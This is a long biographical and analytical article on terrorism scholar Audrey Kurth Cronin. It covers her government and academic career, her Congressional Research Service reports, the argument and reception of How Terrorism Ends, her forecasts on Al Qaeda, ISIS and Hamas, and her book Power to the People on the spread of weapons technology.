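# Audrey Kurth Cronin: career, books and work at Carnegie Mellon

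## How did Cronin come to study terrorism, and what did she do in government?

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of terrorism, strategy and military technology who directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology in Pittsburgh. Her two best-known books are *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), on how terrorist groups decline and disappear, and *Power to the People* (2020), on the technologies that private individuals can now turn into weapons. Until 2011 she spent much of her working life in or near the US government, drafting strategy at the Pentagon, advising Congress and teaching at a military college.

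### Russia, Oxford and Austria

Cronin spent part of her teenage years in the American embassy in Moscow, where her father was naval attaché and later defense attaché. In *The Good Fight*, an Association of Marshall Scholars interview, she said that this Russian background sets her apart from many long-standing American terrorism experts, who began with the Middle East.

Cronin earned her undergraduate degree in public and international affairs at Princeton, graduating summa cum laude. She read there about "propaganda of the deed", the nineteenth-century revolutionary idea that a violent act can spread a cause better than words. Her main example was Narodnaya Volya (People's Will), the Russian group that killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881.

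Cronin then studied at St Antony's College, Oxford, from 1981 to 1984 on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study at British universities, and earned an MPhil and a DPhil in international relations. Most of her coursework dealt with war and the major powers, but her supervisor, Adam Roberts, knew a great deal about terrorism, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was setting off bombs in London. Cronin told the Association of Marshall Scholars that she narrowly missed the bombing of the Harrods department store, and that a bomb threat later emptied her student house in the middle of the night. She wanted to understand why small groups would deliberately attack civilians for political ends.

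That is how she remembers it some forty years later, but at the time she wrote diplomatic history. Her dissertation became her first book, *Great Power Politics and the Struggle over Austria, 1945–1955* (1986), about the talks in which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to settle the future of Austria, which all four had occupied. The Soviet government rejected every settlement for eight years, then abruptly agreed in 1955 to withdraw its troops and accept Austria as a neutral Western state. Cronin worked from newly declassified British and American documents and from interviews with Austrians who had taken part. She follows the talks through the failed Paris initiative of 1949 and a stalemate that lasted until March 1953, when Stalin died.

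One review reprinted by her publisher commends her for departing from the view, common at the time, that neutrality was the key to the settlement. Vojtech Mastny, a historian of the Cold War, expected the book to remain the last word on the origins of Austrian neutrality for a long time. Cronin returned to the subject in *East-west-negotiations over Austria in 1949* (1989), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary History* whose title presents the 1949 talks as a turning point in the Cold War.

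By Cronin's own account, studying Austria led her to Afghanistan, and studying Afghanistan led her to terrorism. She does not explain how Austria led her to Afghanistan, but the Soviet army had occupied both countries and left both under an international agreement. She followed Afghanistan through the 1990s, and her attention moved from the great powers to the mujahideen, the Islamist fighters who had resisted the Soviet occupation, and then, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to Osama bin Laden and Al Qaeda.

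### The Pentagon, and a gap in the record

After Oxford, Cronin held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's biography, *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, lists without a date. According to the same biography, she served "periodically" in the executive branch, including in the policy office of the Secretary of Defense, where she drafted parts of the Secretary's strategic plan.

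Some of this work was for Fred Charles Iklé, probably in the 1980s, since he was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy for most of the Reagan administration. In Five Books' *The best books on Terrorism*, an interview about her reading, Cronin said that she wrote strategic documents for him "for a short time" early in her career. She calls his book *Every War Must End* "a kind of intellectual godfather" to her research on how terrorist campaigns end. Iklé published it in the 1970s, during the Vietnam War, but he drew on the two world wars and Korea, and the first edition did not mention Vietnam. He argued that the way a war ends matters more than what happens in the middle of it, and that governments in the middle of a war are badly placed to see this. They indulge in wishful thinking, trust biased estimates and fight among themselves, and the sacrifices already made distort how they weigh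 gains against losses.

Little else is documented about the years between Harvard and Congress. The World Economic Forum's *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, another short biography, also lists the office of the Secretary of the Navy and the US embassy in Moscow among the places where she has served, again without dates. Neither biography dates any post she held in the decade and a half before she joined the Congressional Research Service, and the 1989 article on Austria is one of the few parts of her career in that period with a known date.

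Cronin must have joined the Congressional Research Service between late 2001 and the end of 2002. She recalls that members of Congress and their staffs were still dealing with the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 when she arrived, and by the winter of 2002–03 the journal *International Security* was describing her as "of the Congressional Research Service".

### Writing for Congress

Cronin was Specialist in Terrorism at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that writes nonpartisan analysis for members of the US Congress. She worked in its division for foreign affairs, defense and trade. A CRS specialist covers one subject for members of both parties. The published reports typically set out what is known, give the arguments on each side and end with options that Congress might consider. Cronin says much of her policy work has never become public.

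Outside the Service she could be blunter. In *Behind the Curve* (2002), her article for *International Security*, she called the American response to terrorism "reactive and anachronistic". She argued that the United States was using a strategy designed for states against a threat that came mostly from non-state groups, and that it used military force because force promised quick results. She traced the terrorist backlash to unintended effects of globalization and to weaknesses in the Arab region, both of which the United States had failed to address. She wanted it to make more use of the subtler tools of statecraft. Her CRS reports from the following year discuss many of the same issues in more guarded language.

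Cronin says her first public report for Congress was about the anthrax attacks. The best candidate is the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*, dated March 28, 2003, but it may not be the one she means, because it mentions the anthrax letters only in passing. It covers the broader question of whether terrorists, who had rarely used such weapons, were about to start using them more.

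Cronin gave four reasons to think so. Militant religious groups had grown from 2 of the 64 terrorist groups identified in 1980 to 25 of 58 in 1995, though she added in a footnote that changes in classification might explain part of the rise. Such groups might feel less bound by what ordinary supporters would tolerate. Technical information was spreading, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had weakened control over its arsenal. Groups were also operating farther from home, where they had less reason to fear killing their own people. The last reason, which she thought perhaps the most important, was that Al Qaeda had shown a clear interest in the weapons.

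She weighed this against the obstacles, and ranked technical difficulty first. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, facilities, time and expertise, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people, fell far short of what the group intended. Conventional explosives had killed far more people than chemical or biological weapons. A volunteer willing to die instantly in an explosion might not be willing to die slowly from disease or poison. Groups also tend to copy methods that have already worked.

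The growth of religious terrorism supports both sides of this argument. It loosens the restraints on mass killing, but a group that mainly wants to kill as many enemies as possible has good reason to choose a more reliable weapon. Cronin did not resolve the point and warned against making too much of it. The figures she cited were reassuring but limited. Recorded hoaxes rose from 25 in 2000 to 603 in 2001, while actual incidents fell from 48 to 25. She concluded that an attack, if it came, would most likely have small physical effects and much larger psychological ones. Congress therefore had to prepare the public without advertising the threat, since panic would be one of an attacker's aims.

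The report came out in the first days of the Iraq war, and in its last pages Cronin raised the danger that Iraqi weapons or weapons scientists might fall into terrorist hands. She noted that nobody outside government yet knew the full nature of the Iraqi programs. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. A second paper, *Al Qaeda after the Iraq Conflict*, followed in May 2003, eleven days after suicide bombers struck three housing compounds for Westerners in Riyadh. In it, Cronin laid out two views of the group. Some observers had taken the arrest of senior leaders and the lack of major attacks during the Iraq campaign as signs that Al Qaeda was crippled, while others thought it was gaining recruits and becoming looser and more decentralized.

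### Suicide attacks and the meaning of "terrorist"

Her most substantial report of that year, *Terrorists and Suicide Attacks* (August 28, 2003), covered what suicide attacks are, why organizations use them, which groups were likely to carry them out against Americans, and what the United States could do.

Its central finding is that an organization usually recruits suicide attackers, indoctrinates them and picks the target, so a government that wants to stop the attacks should study the organization's structure and culture. Cronin wrote that the attackers are almost never deranged. Research had found most of them psychologically normal, and they generally choose to attack, whether out of grief, humiliation, religious longing or loyalty to a community. The tactic is also not limited to one religion. The Tamil Tigers, a secular separatist group in Sri Lanka, had by then carried out more than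 half of all suicide attacks worldwide.

Cronin explained the revival of suicide attacks historically. Russian radicals of the late nineteenth century often expected to die beside their targets because their bombs were crude. Better explosives made this unnecessary for much of the twentieth century. Then airport screening and guarded perimeters made other attacks harder. In 1983, suicide bombers in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and the United States and France later pulled their forces out of Lebanon. Al Qaeda cited that withdrawal as proof that the tactic worked against democracies. Cronin's earlier example of Narodnaya Volya suggested otherwise, since its members died willingly for their cause, yet the tsarist police destroyed the group long before the revolution.

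The report's policy options combined offensive measures (strikes on terrorist organizations, intelligence, efforts to stop recruitment) with defensive ones such as physical barriers, screening and preparing the public to stay calm. Killing a group's leaders can weaken it or give its followers a martyr to act for, and Cronin wrote that the result "depends upon the group and the political context." She returned to the question with far more cases in *How Terrorism Ends*.

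Cronin wrote that very few people in the United States had the training to analyze terrorist organizations in depth, and that universities were wary of funding a field whose fortunes rose and fell with the latest attack. She suggested that Congress support training programs like those the country had once set up to study the Soviet threat, the field in which she herself had been educated.

The report also contains an early version of the definition of terrorism that she still uses. She defined "terrorists" as nonstate actors who use or threaten violence for political ends against noncombatants or civilians. Some twenty years later she gave the Association of Marshall Scholars nearly the same definition, describing terrorism as the "use or threat of violence by nonstate actors against noncombatants for a political end". She lists four features underlying this definition: terrorism is political,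 it uses violence symbolically to reach an audience, it deliberately targets noncombatants, and it is carried out by nonstate actors. The one-sentence version omits the audience, so read literally it would also cover a political murder that the killers hoped to keep secret.

Cronin accepted in 2003 that a definition of terrorism limited to attacks on noncombatants strictly excluded suicide attacks on American soldiers in Iraq. The Beirut bombing was disputed because, she noted, most people counted off-duty soldiers as noncombatants but others did not, especially outside the United States.

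The restriction to nonstate actors draws a more common objection, that governments terrorize civilians too, and on a larger scale. Cronin says she sympathizes, but she answers that international law already has names for what states do, among them genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, while violence by nonstate groups that outgrows ordinary policing has no such names. This is a good practical reason for keeping the word narrow, and Cronin does not claim it is more than that. It does not follow that the two kinds of violence differ in nature or wickedness, and someone who wants to compare them will need another term. Cronin considers terrorism a word like war or sovereignty, whose meaning the world has never agreed on.

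### Lists of groups, and a book on strategy

Two more CRS papers covered the official American list of foreign terrorist organizations. *The "FTO List" and Congress* (October 2003) explained the list to the legislators who had to oversee it. The Secretary of State designates the groups under immigration law after consulting other departments, and at that time each designation lapsed after two years unless the Secretary renewed it.

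The companion volume, *Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (2004), which Cronin wrote with Huda Aden, Adam Frost and Benjamin Jones, is a 111-page reference work on 36 of the listed groups. Each entry gives a group's aims, history, favored tactics, areas of operation, strength, funding, links to other groups and record of attacks on Americans, followed by the issues likely to concern Congress. The entry on Hamas, for instance, describes its social-service and armed wings, and records that although Hamas bombings in Israel had killed some US citizens, the group had not intentionally targeted American interests. The volume offers no general theory, but it covers dozens of groups under the same headings, an approach Cronin later used to study how terrorist groups end.

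In January 2004 she and James Ludes published *Attacking Terrorism: Elements of a Grand Strategy*, a collection of essays. The contributors included her former supervisor, Adam Roberts, and her husband, Patrick Cronin, whom she had met at Oxford. David Rapoport and Martha Crenshaw, two established scholars of terrorism whose work she had relied on in the report on suicide attacks, also contributed.

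### Back to Oxford, then the National War College

Cronin returned to Oxford in 2005 as director of studies of the Oxford-Leverhulme Programme on the Changing Character of War, at Nuffield College. She held the post until 2007 and kept a nonresident research position there afterward.

From 2007 to 2011 she taught at the National War College in Washington, which prepares military officers and civilian officials for senior posts. She directed one of its core courses. War on the Rocks' *Audrey Kurth Cronin* calls the subject military strategy, while bepress' *Audrey Cronin* calls it war and statecraft. Neither biography describes the syllabus, but the second name suggests a course on how force serves political ends, a steady theme of her teaching. In 2015, when she was at American University, she told Five Books that she liked to use Alistair Horne's *A Savage War of Peace* with her students.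 The book covers the Algerian war of independence, which France lost even though its army defeated the enemy militarily.

Her field studies for the War College took her to Algeria, India, Pakistan, Tunisia, Colombia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. At other points in her career, she advised the Independent Monitoring Commission in Belfast, which monitored the paramilitary ceasefires in Northern Ireland, and returned to Russia for meetings between the American and Russian academies of sciences on preventing nuclear and radiological terrorism. She published *How Terrorism Ends* in 2009, halfway through her time at the War College, and left for George Mason University's School of Public Policy in September 2011.

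## What does How Terrorism Ends argue, and does the argument hold?

Cronin opens *How Terrorism Ends* by observing that terrorist campaigns always end, and asks why. Most writing on terrorist groups deals with their origins, ideology and behavior. Cronin thinks the causes of a campaign rarely explain its end, because the first attacks permanently change the politics around them. She had sketched the argument in a 2006 article, "How al-Qaida Ends," and published a short book, *Ending Terrorism: Lessons for Defeating al-Qaida*, in 2008, while teaching at the National War College.

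### Three actors and 457 groups

Cheryl Graham's review of the book lists the three actors in Cronin's model of a terrorist campaign as the group, the government and the audience. Governments tend to forget the audience. In a 2009 review for The National, Justin Vogt describes how they treat a terrorist group like a state that bombs cities to force concessions. Often the group mainly wants the government to hit back. Retaliation is likely to hurt the public more than the terrorists, and the anger it causes can bring the group support.

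Cronin told Five Books that the most effective terrorist strategies are provocation, polarization and mobilization. All three let a weak organization turn a government's strength against that government. Provocation means goading a state into overreacting. Polarization means dividing a population until there is no governable middle. Mobilization means attacking one target to impress a different audience.

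Cronin described her evidence in Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues' *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (2011), which the scholarly network H-Diplo published as a set of reviews with her reply. She built a database of 457 groups active since 1968, compared several dozen cases in more depth, and compared both with the longer history of modern terrorism, so that each method could check the others. John Schindler, one of the reviewers, wrote that the list includes nearly every terrorist band of recent decades and every group with a significant following. For each group, Cronin recorded how long it lasted, whether and how far it negotiated with the state it attacked, and how far it achieved its aims.

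The average group lasted about eight years, and only about 5 percent of groups achieved their goals. Vogt reported both figures in 2009. In 2023, while chairing a briefing on Gaza, he recalled the success rate as 8 percent, and Cronin replied that she thought it was "even a little less than that." She added that the figure refers to a group's strategic goals, so it depends on a judgment about what those goals were. The average lifespan is also a poor guide to the groups that worry governments most. The Provisional IRA, one of her main cases, fought for almost three decades.

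### The six endings

Decapitation, the capture or killing of a leader, has mostly ended groups that were small and young. At a 2024 panel for Foreign Affairs, Cronin said that these groups were usually less than ten years old, hierarchical and built around a cult of personality. She also found that arresting leaders tends to work better than killing them. One of her cases is the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought the Turkish state. Turkey captured its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999, and he told his followers from prison to stop fighting, which a dead leader could not have done. The PKK took up arms again in 2004.

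Most terrorist groups never negotiate. Cronin argues that this is because a group that lives by violence may care more about its survival than its cause. Abrahms (2010), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick?*, gives the example of the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad responded with more attacks, although the accords would have advanced the territorial aims they professed. Once a group is established, however, talking to it does not seem to prolong its campaign, and refusing to talk does not shorten it. Cronin therefore recommends negotiation as a way to contain violence and split a movement over many years. The Provisional IRA gave up its campaign without coming close to a united Ireland.

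The African National Congress is one of the few groups that succeeded. Graham notes that Cronin ties its victory over apartheid to the end of the Cold War, and that success usually coincides with some wider political change. Cronin argues that the successful groups won despite their attacks on civilians. Such attacks can still bring a group recruits, morale and cohesion, which helps explain why groups keep making them.

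Failure covers groups that fall apart or lose their supporters, and Cronin thinks a backlash against the violence may be the most common ending. The Egyptian group Gamaa Islamiya had killed 1,200 people in five years when its gunmen killed 62 more at the ruins of Luxor in 1997. The massacre caused such disgust that the group's leaders realized they had lost the people they were trying to win over, and the attacks stopped.

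Almost every government tries repression. It can work, especially for undemocratic governments, but it does terrible harm. Peru crushed the Maoist group Shining Path, but in the process it turned from a democracy into an autocracy and carried out more than 7,300 extrajudicial killings. Russia leveled Grozny, the Chechen capital, an approach that Cronin says "succeeds in destroying terrorism because it destroys everything."

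Finally, some groups turn to another kind of violence. The FARC in Colombia drifted from communism to the cocaine trade, and Abu Sayyaf in the Philippines came to resemble a gang of robbers. Others grow into insurgencies or fight conventional wars, which can kill far more people than their terrorism did. Cronin counts these shifts as endings because her subject is terrorism, but she warns that they may not bring peace.

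### How Al Qaeda was supposed to end

One of the book's longest chapters applies all six endings to Al Qaeda. Cronin ruled out success because the group had no hope of reaching its long-term goals. She did not expect the loss of its leaders or military force to destroy it. She thought negotiating with the core was pointless, though talks with some outlying groups that used its name might achieve something. Al Qaeda might also turn to insurgency or conventional warfare, which would be no improvement. The best prospect, in her view, was that it would fail through infighting, inconsistency and loss of support.

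Cronin wanted governments to help this along by splitting the affiliates from the core, partly by negotiating with the affiliates. The National compares this to the "Awakening," in which the United States enlisted former Sunni insurgents against Al Qaeda in Iraq. She also proposed offering members a way out, as prosecutors do with Mafia captains, which would make members suspect one another even if few accepted.

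Al Qaeda survived after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, which supports Cronin's view of decapitation. She later told Five Books that the group had shown clear signs of implosion, including ideological quarrels, targeting mistakes and lost popular support, but that the United States had come to rely too heavily on drone strikes and that the strikes had turned anger back on it. In *Is this How to Win the "War on Terrorism"?*, a Lawfare essay published thirteen years after the September 11 attacks, she argued that the United States did not know what the end of its war on terrorism would look like.

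Cronin's advice to separate Al Qaeda's affiliates from its core has held up less well. The Islamic State (ISIS) grew out of Al Qaeda in Iraq, broke with the parent organization and became the more dangerous of the two. Cronin had not recommended that kind of split, but it showed that an affiliate can leave Al Qaeda without becoming more moderate.

### What the reviewers objected to

The three reviewers in the H-Diplo roundtable all admired the book. Max Abrahms, a political scientist who had published his own study of why terrorism fails, pointed out that Cronin never compares terrorism's success rate with that of other forms of pressure. She also makes no allowance for how extreme terrorists' demands often are. Cronin agreed that her statistics leave the question open and said answering it was not the book's purpose. Her reply is fair, but it limits what the 5 percent figure can show. A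 group that wants to overthrow every government in its region would probably fail whatever methods it used.

Abrahms also read the book as support for the view that people join terrorist groups more for comradeship than for political results. Cronin declined to endorse that view. She thought both this theory and its rival, which treats terrorists as political strategists, paid too little attention to the audience.

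Richard English, a historian of the IRA, worried about how much detail such a wide survey loses. In the case he knew best, he found that Cronin had wrongly said the British government "stood down" loyalist paramilitaries in the 1980s. The government had never run them and had jailed many of their members. Cronin accepted the correction and explained that she had to cut her manuscript from 210,000 words to the 120,000 her publisher required, and that most of the cuts came from the individual cases.

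English also objected to her definition. Groups such as the IRA and Hezbollah often attacked soldiers, and he found it odd to call only some of the dead victims of terrorism when a bomb kills soldiers and civilians in the same building. Cronin defended her definition, saying that she did not class the 1983 bombing of the US Marine headquarters in Beirut as terrorism, because it targeted combatants. In her 2003 report for Congress, she had treated that case as disputed. Her answer is consistent with her definition, but it does not settle how to count groups that attack both soldiers and civilians, and her database contains many of them.

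Schindler, a former intelligence officer, complained that Cronin treats disputed events as settled. Many people blamed Chechen terrorists for the 1999 apartment bombings in Russia, which helped restart the war in Chechnya, but some investigators suspect the Russian security service. In Algeria, Schindler argued, military intelligence had penetrated the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) and directed massacres to discredit it. Cronin replied that he had quoted her selectively. In the full passage on Algeria, she reports suspicions that the security services were complicit in the killings. For Chechnya, she referred him to a longer chapter she had published elsewhere. She thought more discussion of agents provocateurs would not have changed her conclusions.

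She was right about the quotation, but it is less clear whether her conclusions would have stood, at least for Algeria. If the state staged some of the massacres, it was partly responsible for the public revulsion against the GIA, and the case is weaker evidence that brutal groups defeat themselves. Jon Alterman, who introduced the roundtable, thought that such doubts muddied the analysis but did not disqualify it, since it rests on many other cases.

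A year before the book appeared, Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation published a similar study, *How Terrorist Groups End*. They also thought military force was a poor way to end a terrorist group. According to Small Wars Journal, they credited local police and intelligence services with 73 percent of the failures of religious terrorist groups. Cronin's six endings have no separate category for policing. A group that police dismantle through arrests could count as decapitation, repression or failure, so her scheme is less useful to a government choosing between military force and policing. The two studies also seem to disagree about politics, since Jones and Libicki found that joining the political process was the most common ending. Part of the difference is that they looked at how defunct groups had ended, while Cronin found that few groups negotiate at all.

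### The Islamic State

By 2015 ISIS held large parts of Iraq and Syria. In *ISIS Is Not a Terrorist Group*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Cronin (2015) argued that the machinery built to fight Al Qaeda could not simply be redirected at ISIS, contrary to what many in Washington assumed. She argued that ISIS was neither a branch of Al Qaeda nor its next stage, and recommended a long effort to contain it, short of full-scale war.

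She still thought her framework could show how ISIS would end. In an interview with Five Books, she compared ISIS to the GIA, whose terrorism in the 1990s had grown into a war that killed at least 120,000 people. She predicted that ISIS would end through a conventional military response by local and regional forces, combined with revulsion among the people it wanted to win over. She warned against sending hundreds of thousands of Western troops, because ISIS propaganda promised a final battle against a Western army.

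This was a good forecast. Iraqi forces and Syrian militias did most of the fighting on the ground, with heavy American air support, and ISIS lost its last territory in Syria in 2019. But the group survived, as Cronin pointed out in 2024, when Israeli officials were citing the defeat of ISIS as a model for destroying Hamas.

### Hamas

On October 7, 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 240 hostages. In her first *Foreign Affairs* article on the war, summarized that November in Al-Quds' *Technology has reduced the large military gap between Hamas and Israel* (2023), Cronin argued that Hamas could not destroy Israel and so had tried to provoke it into overreacting. She advised Israel to use less force and protect Palestinian civilians better.

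She was more specific a month later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel's Military Strategy in Gaza*, the briefing that Vogt chaired. She said that Israel had a military objective but no political plan for reaching an outcome, and that another group would take Hamas's place if Israel kept killing thousands of civilians. She expected Israel to reduce its use of heavy force within about three weeks. Heavy fighting continued, with pauses, until the ceasefire of October 2025.

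Her main article on the subject, "How Hamas Ends," came out in mid-2024, and The Jewish Independent's *A radical suggestion for destroying Hamas* (2024) quotes it at length. Cronin argued that force could weaken Hamas's hold on Gaza, but that the group would reemerge in some form unless the territorial dispute was settled. She thought Hamas was far more likely to fail through popular backlash, because it ruled by arrest and torture and had built tunnels to protect its fighters but nothing to protect civilians. She argued that Israel should therefore send massive amounts of aid, share plans for rebuilding Gaza and make clear that it distinguished Hamas from ordinary Gazans. In her view, Israel was instead punishing Gazans collectively and hoping they would blame Hamas.

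Eyal Hulata, a former Israeli national security adviser, had answered an earlier version of this argument in the Brookings Institution's *Analyzing Israel's Strategy in Gaza* (2024). He said that Israeli spokesmen, himself included, had tried to publicize what Hamas did to its own people, but that it was very hard to get any pro-Israeli account into the international media. His main point was that Hamas must no longer control Gaza, because otherwise it would rearm. His reply addresses Cronin's advice about publicity but not her advice about aid. At the same event, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* cited a poll in which support for Hamas had risen from 12 to 44 percent in the West Bank in about three months, and from 38 to 42 percent in Gaza.

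Ophir Falk, an adviser to Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, also disagreed with Cronin. The two debated the question in *Can Hamas Be Left to Defeat Itself?*, an exchange in the letters pages of *Foreign Affairs* (Falk and Cronin, 2024).

At the Foreign Affairs panel that August, Cronin said that Israel had killed more than a hundred Hamas leaders without ending the group. She said Hamas was old, networked and tied to a territory, unlike any group in her cases that decapitation had ended. When the moderator asked whether Hamas was very likely to be stronger in a few years, she replied, "Yes, in a few years." But Dennis Ross, a former US envoy to the Middle East who was also on the panel, thought Israel could dismantle Hamas's military capabilities and end its control of Gaza, and might be close to doing both.

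By the middle of 2026 Cronin's forecast looked wrong. Abumousa (2026), in *The End of Hamas*, wrote that the war had damaged the group beyond recovery. He said Hamas had lost its essential military infrastructure, its patrons' backing and the power to govern Gaza, and that its leadership was fragmented. He acknowledged that most analysts disagreed and considered Hamas weakened but far from finished. The "few years" in Cronin's forecast have not quite passed, and a successor could still appear. But even a CTC Sentinel essay that made no prediction described the choices facing Hamas as existential.

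The shift in Gazan public opinion is more awkward for her argument. According to Abumousa, many Gazans came to blame Hamas for starting the war. Cronin had hoped for this backlash, but it came even though Israel largely ignored her advice, in a war that damaged or destroyed 90 percent of Gaza's homes and killed about 4 percent of its people. Her framework can accommodate this outcome too, since she warned in 2023 that Gaza might come to look like Grozny, and she accepts in her chapter on repression that force on that scale can destroy a group. Because the framework has six possible endings, which can also combine, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. Its best test is therefore her forecasts about particular groups, which have been good on Al Qaeda's leaders and on ISIS but poor so far on Hamas.

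### Reception

Reviewers received the book warmly. In the *Naval War College Review*, Stigler (2011) praised Cronin for organizing it by ways of ending terrorism rather than by group, which he thought would make it very useful to policy makers. The publisher's page quotes Robin Wright of *The New Yorker*, who called it "a landmark study." It also quotes a cooler review by Peter Krause in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, who found that the book raised more questions than it answered but thought this might be a good thing in so new a field. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named it one of its Outstanding Academic Titles for 2010.

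## Why did she turn from terrorist groups to the technologies they use?

Cronin began writing about technology before she published *How Terrorism Ends*. In 2006, while at Oxford, she argued in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* that cheap communications were changing who fights and why. Over the next thirteen years she extended the argument to weapons, which led to her second well-known book, *Power to the People*.

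### Pamphlets and cell phones

In *Cyber-Mobilization* (2006), Cronin compared the internet with the printing trade of the French Revolution. In August 1793 the revolutionary government decreed a *levée en masse*, which obliged the whole population to serve the war effort. A year later France, with about 25 million people, had almost 1.2 million men under arms. *Levée* means both "levy" and "uprising," and Cronin thought the second meaning mattered more, because people had to want to fight. The revolutionaries had freed the presses, and the number of journals in Paris rose from 4 to a peak of 335. Cheap pamphlets, songs and pictures reached even people who could not read.

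She saw the same changes in 2006, when insurgents in Iraq were posting films of their attacks and looking for recruits in chat rooms. She thought ordinary websites, DVDs and cell phones would move people to physical violence, and that American officials, who worried about sophisticated cyberattacks, were missing this larger danger. She wanted the United States to mount a "counter-mobilization," but said little about what it would involve.

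Later events supported the forecast. ISIS recruited abroad through social media, and in *Power to the People* Cronin put the number of recruits above 40,000. Cheap communication still did not make recruiting easy. In an *H-Diplo* roundtable on the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Jennifer Spindel cited one of Cronin's own examples, an ISIS recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman.

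### George Mason and American University

Cronin joined George Mason in 2011, where she founded and ran a graduate program in international security and got it accredited, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin Named Director of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security* (2023). In August 2016 she moved to American University's School of International Service. She was founding director of its Center for Security, Innovation, and New Technology from 2019 to 2022, according to American University's *Former CSINT Team Members*. She wanted "a bigger voice for the social sciences and humanities" in debates about technology, as she put it in American University's *A More Secure Future*. The university made her a Distinguished Professor in 2021. The center continued after she left, and three professors became its co-directors in 2024.

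Graduate assistants from both universities helped Cronin build the two databases behind *Power to the People*, one on innovation in political violence generally and the other on innovation by terrorists. She says the data took ten years to collect, so she must have started around the time *How Terrorism Ends* came out. Most experts believed terrorists were conservative in their choice of weapons and preferred guns and bombs, and she wondered whether that would last. She also thought scholars had concentrated on ideologies, leaders and organizations, and had good data only from about 1970. Much of that criticism applies to her own *How Terrorism Ends*, whose database begins in 1968.

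### Open and closed innovation

In *Power to the People*, Cronin (2020) argues that ordinary people now have access to means of mass violence that states once monopolized, and that governments are failing to stop this. She begins her explanation by distinguishing two kinds of technological revolution.

In a closed revolution, governments or scientific elites control who can use a new technology. Nuclear weapons, radar and battleships were expensive, rare and hard to build, and states protected them with secrecy and security clearances. In an open revolution, anyone can buy the technology, use it, pass it on and invent new purposes for it. Open technologies have to be easy to use, but they can be complex inside. Most people who fly a drone with a smartphone do not understand how either works.

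In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, a *Parameters* article based on the book, Cronin (2020) dates the current open period from 1993, when the US government deliberately turned maturing information technologies over to commerce. Public money had paid for the early internet, satellite navigation and the main components of the smartphone. Companies then sold the results worldwide, while the armed forces kept planning around large, secret programs. Cronin points out that the 1993 policy also made Chinese economic espionage much easier.

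Cronin finds a precedent in the late nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel experimented in a backyard shed, Guglielmo Marconi in an attic and the Wright brothers in a home workshop. Cronin says their high explosives, radio and airplane each cost less than $1,000 to develop, and all three became essential to armies, which had not requested them. Before 1914, European governments understood the naval race between Britain and Germany but not how civilian inventions would change war. Cronin thinks strategists who watch only the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) risk making the same mistake.

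### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Armies took little interest because they found it too unstable for artillery, but revolutionaries adopted it, including Narodnaya Volya, which Cronin had studied at Princeton. Imitators sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to restrict a product that railroads and mines depended on. Between 1867 and 1934, bombers struck in 52 countries, and newspaper coverage of each attack encouraged others.

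Cronin's most striking evidence is that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory (Hammes, 2020, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*). This suggests that the supply of explosives influenced where bombings happened. But manufacturers built their factories near mines, railroads and industrial cities, where there were also more discontented workers and more targets. A 150-mile radius also covers much of industrial Europe.

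The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in the late 1940s, kept it secret and did not export it even to North Korea during the Korean War. Newspapers around the world first showed it in 1956, in the hands of a Hungarian insurgent. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win allies and earn money. Factories opened in China, in Egypt and across the Soviet bloc, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. The gun was light and very reliable, and a conscript could learn to use it quickly.

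Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She thinks the Kalashnikov is an important and neglected part of the reason for the increase. The figures cannot show how much the rifle contributed, because in the same decades the European empires ended and two superpowers were willing to arm and pay rebels.

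### What makes a weapon spread

Cronin uses these histories to list the traits that make a technology attractive to violent individuals and small groups. Such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It has many uses, some of them unexpected, and is no longer at the cutting edge. It also works with other new technologies and has some symbolic power. The Kalashnikov, for instance, appears on the flag of Mozambique.

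Cronin calls this theory "lethal empowerment." It draws on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of disruptive innovation, in which a cheaper and simpler product can displace a better one. A weapon with these traits will usually be worse than what a modern army has, but it helps small groups recruit, strike from farther away and coordinate their attacks.

Small drones fit the list best. Private companies make nearly all of them, and hobbyists can buy them in ordinary stores. In 2017, ISIS flew 70 drone missions against Iraqi forces in 24 hours and almost halted their movements. Cronin also describes right-wing extremists and radical libertarians using encrypted platforms to share computer files of firearm designs for 3-D printing.

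She says less about synthetic biology, at least in the *Parameters* article, where she only lists gene-editing tools and simple gene-splicing kits among the technologies now open to the public. Her criteria for a weapon include being simple to use and effective, which is a reason for caution here. In her 2003 report for Congress, she ranked technical difficulty first among the obstacles to biological and chemical attacks.

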